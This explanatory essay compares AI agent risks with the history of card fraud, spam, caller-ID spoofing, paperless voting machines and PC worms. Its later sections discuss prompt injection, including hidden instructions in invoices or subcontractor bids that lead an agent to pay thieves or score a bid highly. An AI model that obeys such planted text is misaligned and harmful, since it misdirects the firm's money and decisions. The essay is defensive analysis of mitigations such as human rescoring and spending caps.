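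Refunds then spare customers most of the remaining loss. Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* reports that British customers got all their money back in over 98% of cases where someone used their account without permission. The loss moves to a bank or a shop, which can spread it over millions of sales by including it in its prices. American businesses paid $198.25 billion in card fees in 2025, according to Nilson Report. Fraud on American cards cost about $14 billion in 2024, so it could double and still be a small part of what businesses pay to accept cards.

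Refund rules also affect how much banks learn about their own systems. In 1992, Anderson investigated cash-machine fraud for hundreds of British customers who were suing their banks. In the United States, banks already bore the burden of proof in such disputes, and Anderson thought this rule had encouraged them to install better security, including cameras. His paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail* cites an estimate that false claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

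British banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. The banks reasoned that a computer fault would cause false withdrawals all over the country, while most disputed withdrawals happened near the customer's home or workplace. But a dishonest clerk at the local branch would also have used a cash machine nearby. Because staff sent complainants away and kept no central record of the complaints, the banks couldn't study the pattern properly.

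In June 1992, a British minister claimed that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. During a lawsuit, the admitted rate rose in stages to one in 34,000. Anderson guessed that the true rate was about one in 10,000. At that rate, someone who used a machine every week for 50 years would have about a one-in-four chance of a problem. An AI vendor that blamed every bad payment on the customer's instructions could underestimate its agent's failures in the same way.

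Between 2003 and 2006, British banks introduced cards with a chip, which is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe. Counterfeiting rose at first. As Anderson and Murdoch (2014) explain in *EMV*, customers now typed their PINs into shop terminals as well as cash machines. Criminals tampered with the terminals to record the PINs and card details, then made magnetic-stripe copies that worked in cash machines. Counterfeit fraud took five years to fall back to its old level. It has since become rare, with losses of £4.7 million in 2025, down from £36.9 million in 2016. UK Finance credits the chips and their gradual adoption in other countries.

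The chip did almost nothing to protect purchases made online or by phone, which accounted for 71% of British card fraud losses in 2025. Banks added checks such as passcodes sent to the customer's phone, and criminals began tricking people into reading the codes out. The number of these remote frauds rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, but the checks cut the average loss from £300 to £132.

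The United States adopted chips in payment cards about ten years after Britain. *Chips, PINs, and the Law and Economics of Payment Card Fraud* (Cooper and Zywicki) describes how the card networks achieved this without a government order, by making any bank or merchant that hadn't adopted chips liable for the resulting fraud. But *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) found that counterfeit fraud had not declined on one of the two main types of debit-card network.

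The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* gives fraud losses on debit cards from the banks its rule covers, and how they were shared. Multiplying the two gives each party's loss per $100 spent:

| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that issued the cards | 4.7¢ | 5.0¢ |
| Merchants | 3.0¢ | 8.8¢ |
| Cardholders | 0.1¢ | 3.8¢ |
| Total | 7.8¢ | 17.6¢ |

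Card fraud more than doubled, but the banks' loss rate barely changed. Most of the increase fell on merchants and cardholders, who can't redesign the cards. Americans still spent far more with debit cards in 2023 than in 2011. Card use can evidently grow while fraud gets worse, at least while a typical user loses less than 4 cents per $100.

### Email

Spam can be profitable even if almost everyone ignores it. In 2008, researchers at the University of California took over part of a network of hijacked computers and changed the links in its spam to lead to a harmless imitation of an online pharmacy. Almost 350 million messages produced 28 attempted purchases, or about one for every 12 million. Real spammers could still profit at that rate because they used other people's computers to send messages almost for free.

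Around 2010, security companies estimated that spam made up well over 80% of all email. It still made up 44.99% of email worldwide in 2025, according to Kaspersky (2026). Most people see far less of it because their provider filters their mail.

Many early filters worked from fixed lists of suspicious words and addresses. From 2002, filters that learned from each user's mail became popular. If the word "refinance" appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of genuine messages, and half of all mail is spam, a message containing it is about 98% likely to be spam. The filter combines this with evidence from the message's other words. Spammers responded by misspelling words, adding passages of ordinary prose and putting their text into pictures. Filter designers then gave more weight to who had sent a message, where its links led and whether other recipients had reported it.

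Fighting spam favoured large email providers. A company with hundreds of millions of accounts can notice the same message arriving in thousands of them, while someone who runs a mail server for a small firm sees only a few copies. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to prove that their messages came from the address they claimed, and to keep spam complaints below a set rate. People who run their own servers often find that their legitimate messages end up in spam folders. Email is still in use, but a few companies now have a lot of influence over which messages arrive.

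Spam filters work well enough for people because their mistakes usually do little harm. A user can delete a missed advertisement in a second and check the spam folder for a genuine message. The same filter may not be good enough for an agent that reads the inbox. If it stops 99.9% of 10,000 malicious emails, ten still get through, and the agent might follow instructions in one of them before anybody has read it.

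### Telephone calls

Caller ID used to be fairly reliable because a small group of phone companies supplied the numbers and trusted one another. Cheap internet calling let almost anyone display a false number. Fraudsters could appear to be calling from a bank, or use the recipient's own area code to look like a neighbour. By the late 2010s, Americans were receiving tens of billions of automated calls a year, though these included appointment reminders and other wanted calls.

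Many people stopped answering calls from unknown numbers. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, eight in ten Americans said they generally didn't answer such calls on their mobile phones. This made it harder for honest callers to reach people too. The response rate in Pew's own telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, and in 2020 health workers struggled to reach people who had been exposed to Covid-19. Fraud was only one reason, as people also had more ways to send a message and less patience with pollsters.

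Phone fraud sharply reduced a stranger's chance of reaching somebody by phone, even though most of the calls that people now ignored did not come from fraudsters. The number of phones in use does not reflect this damage, because people still called their friends and answered calls they expected.

American phone companies have tried to restore some trust by authenticating calls. Under a 2019 law, large companies had to start adding digital signatures to calls on their internet-based networks by mid-2021. The caller's company gives a call the highest of three grades only if it knows the customer and has confirmed that the customer is allowed to use the number. The recipient's company checks the signature and can warn the recipient about a suspicious call or block it.

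Older phone equipment can't carry the signature used to show that a caller is entitled to a number, so some calls lose it on the way. A fraudster can also rent a number legitimately and get the highest grade, so the person who answers still has to decide whether the caller is honest.

### Paperless voting machines

After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress gave the states more than $3 billion to improve their elections. Many counties bought touchscreen machines that stored votes only in electronic memory. In 2003, four computer scientists studied the code of one such machine, made by Diebold, after the code turned up on an open website. They found that a voter with a homemade smartcard could vote many times. In 2006, researchers at Princeton University showed that someone alone with a Diebold machine for a minute could install software that moved votes between candidates.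 The software altered all the machine's records to match and could spread to other machines on memory cards.

In November 2006, touchscreen machines in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no choice for Congress on about 18,000 ballots. The winner's margin was 369 votes. A confusing screen layout probably caused most of the missing votes, but officials had no paper ballots to settle the matter. Florida moved most of its voters to paper by the 2008 election.

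Other governments acted on demonstrations alone. California withdrew its approval of several voting machines in 2007 and allowed them back only under strict limits. Virginia dropped its last paperless machines two months before an election in 2017, after hackers at a conference in Las Vegas broke into several models within hours. The Netherlands returned to paper and pencil after campaigners showed a hacked machine on television. In 2009, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that voters must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge, although it had no evidence that anyone had tampered with the machines.

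A bank can refund a stolen £158, but a country can't easily undo two years of laws passed by the wrong candidate. A successful attack on a voting machine might also leave no evidence, so officials couldn't estimate how often elections had gone wrong, and losing candidates had no good reason to trust the machines' results. Paper ballots were also cheap and familiar, so governments gave up little by returning to them.

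Two American researchers, Ronald Rivest and John Wack, proposed that voting systems be "software-independent", meaning that an undetected fault in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. This standard doesn't require perfect software. Georgia used paperless machines until 2019, then bought ones that print a ballot. In November 2020, its officials counted about 5 million presidential ballots by hand and confirmed the winner, whose margin was about 12,000 votes. The count didn't convince everybody. Sarasota's officials could not have held a hand count because their machines didn't print ballots.

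Doubt hasn't had the same effect everywhere. Brazil has used voting machines without paper ballots for over two decades, and in 2021 its Congress rejected a proposal to add printed votes. Brazil introduced the machines partly because fraud with paper ballots had been common, so paper looked like a worse alternative there than in the Netherlands.

### Personal-computer software

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, often without anyone opening a file. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Two months later, after another worm attack, Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look for an alternative to the software. Gartner gave similar advice about AI browsers in 2025.

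Microsoft designed Windows partly to attract programmers, whose applications made people want to buy it. Anderson argued that strict security would have made Windows less valuable by making programmers' work harder. Windows NT could restrict what a program did, but most programs ran with such wide permissions that the restrictions had little effect. Users had little reason to insist on restrictions. Anderson cited the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might pay $100 to protect their own computer, but not even $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack a company like Amazon.

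In January 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that security should come before new features. The company stopped most development of Windows for about two months while it trained some 8,500 people and searched for flaws. But two of the worst worms came afterwards. In January 2003, Slammer infected roughly 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, and Blaster spread widely that August. Microsoft had published fixes for the flaws both worms exploited, six months before Slammer and almost four weeks before Blaster, but many customers hadn't installed them.

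Anderson explained in 2001 why finding flaws one at a time favours the attacker. Suppose a program has a million flaws. An attacker finds one in a year, while a much better-funded defender finds 100,000. There is still only a 10% chance that the defender has found the attacker's flaw. Defenders can instead make a change that removes many flaws at once or stops attackers from reaching them. In August 2004, a large update to Windows XP turned on a firewall by default, which blocked unexpected connections from other computers. It protected people from many worms even if they had not installed a fix.

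Worldwide sales of personal computers rose throughout these years, from roughly 130 million in 2001 to more than 200 million in 2005. Most companies had years of files and programs that worked only on Windows, so switching would have cost them more than the worms did. Some customers changed only the part they considered most dangerous, for instance by replacing Microsoft's browser with Firefox. Worms kept spreading after Microsoft's campaign. In 2017, WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers, two months after Microsoft had released a fix.

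### Whether prompt injection is like malware

When researchers find a prompt injection that works, AI companies usually ask them to report it privately, as they would an ordinary software flaw. mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an essay on a security blog, argues that this is a mistake. It says that blocking one prompt does little for users, because someone will soon find another that works, and that calling the problem "fixed" makes users feel safer than they are. The essay compares prompt injection to malware, which is a permanent risk of computers that can run any program. When a new virus appears, security companies share a digital fingerprint of the file as quickly as they can instead of reporting it privately to Microsoft, and nobody claims that blocking one file has fixed malware.

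Måløy's experience with Copilot for Word supports the argument, since his months of silence left customers unaware of a flaw that Microsoft had failed to fix. But publishing a working attack is also risky, because thieves could copy it within hours and might be able to use it on several models. A computer's owner can also update an antivirus program when somebody shares a malware fingerprint, while a company that uses Copilot may be able to do little about a published attack except stop using the product. mbgsec still thinks private reports about an agent's design are useful, since a vendor may have taken a risk without realising it and may be able to correct it.

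A deeper problem with the comparison to malware is that engineers protected many earlier systems by separating instructions from data, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably inside a language model. For example, American long-distance exchanges once received their control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so people could make free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into the phone. Phone companies ended this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

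Websites had a similar weakness. Suppose a site asks for a customer's name and inserts the answer into a command to its database. An attacker can type a command instead of a name, and the database runs it. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. The remedy is to send the command with a gap for the name, then send the name separately. The database treats anything in the gap as text, even if it looks like a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a comparable remedy. Role tags are supposed to separate instructions from other text in the same way, but a model may process text as if it came from the user when it sounds enough like the user, whatever its tag.

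This objection rules out one kind of repair, but the comparison is still useful because personal computers never fully separated instructions from data either. The 2004 update to Windows XP let newer processors block instructions from running in areas of memory meant for data, but attackers got around this by reusing instructions already in the program. Microsoft Office documents also mixed instructions with data, because they could contain small programs called macros. The Melissa virus spread through macros in 1999, yet people kept using Office for more than twenty years before Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet by default in 2022.

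Developers can also use software outside the model to separate instructions from data. If an ordinary program enforces the bookkeeper's list of approved suppliers, hidden text in an invoice can't override the list, because the program follows fixed rules and doesn't read the text. This protects payments better than it protects summaries or recommendations, because nobody can write a list of permitted answers for those.

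### Which case an AI agent resembles

The closest comparison depends on what the agent does, whether the firm can undo a bad result, whether anyone is likely to notice it, and whether there is a record of what happened that the agent can't change.

| Agent's task | Can the firm undo a bad result? | Will anyone notice? | Record outside the agent's control | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying supplies by card | Usually | Probably, on the statement | The bank's | Payment cards |
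| Sorting email into folders | Yes | Perhaps too late for an urgent message | The original emails | Spam filtering |
| Handling requests from strangers | Depends on what it can grant | Only if someone checks who asked | A log of the requests | Telephone calls |
| Scoring subcontractors' bids | Rarely, once work begins | Probably not | The bids, but not a correct score | Paperless voting machines |
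| Writing and running code | Partly, with backups | Perhaps not for months | Saved versions of the code | Personal-computer software |

How an AI agent pays can matter as much as how well it resists attack. In 2024, customers bore 38% of losses from card fraud but about 85% of losses from fraudulent bank transfers, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). In many transfer frauds, the criminal tricks the customer into approving the payment, which makes it harder to claim the money back. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse many such victims, up to £85,000. Even so, victims got back only 65% of the money stolen through these scams in the first half of 2026, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026). It isn't clear how these rules would apply if a criminal tricked an agent instead of a person.

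British banks also check whether the name on a transfer matches the name on the account. This helps when a thief pretends to be a real supplier, and UK Finance reports that losses from these invoice scams fell to £41.3 million in 2025, the lowest since 2020. The check doesn't help when victims pay the seller or investment scheme they meant to pay and it turns out to be dishonest. Losses from those scams rose by 35%, to £437 million. The building firm's false invoice could also get past a name check, because the thief could invent a supplier with the same name as his account.

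Scoring bids may be the hardest task on the list to protect, even though it looks harmless because no money moves. Suppose a roofer hides an instruction in his bid for any AI system to rate it highly. The firm hires him and never learns that another roofer would have been better. The firm still has the bids, so the director can have a person rescore a random sample, similar to Georgia's hand count. If hidden text had changed the result in 5% of several hundred decisions, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The person would have to work from the visible text, without seeing the agent's score.

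Agents that deal with strangers could follow the history of the telephone. If a firm's agent receives enough false invoices, the firm may let it answer only suppliers the firm already knows. The firm would still use the agent as much as ever for its usual business, but an honest new supplier would struggle to get a reply. Counting the agent's users wouldn't measure this loss, just as counting phones doesn't measure how many calls go unanswered.

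A coding agent most resembles the personal computer of 2001, which ran programs with wide permissions and was hard to give up. Saved versions of the code make many mistakes reversible, but only if the agent can't delete them, and they can't undo the leak of a password that the agent has already sent to a thief.

Speed can undermine protections that worked for people. If a bookkeeper makes forty payments a month, a £50 limit on each payment keeps the possible loss to £2,000 a month. An AI agent could make 1,000 payments of £50 in an hour, spending £50,000 before anyone opened the bank statement. The firm would also have to cap the agent's daily spending to get the kind of protection that a card's credit limit provides.
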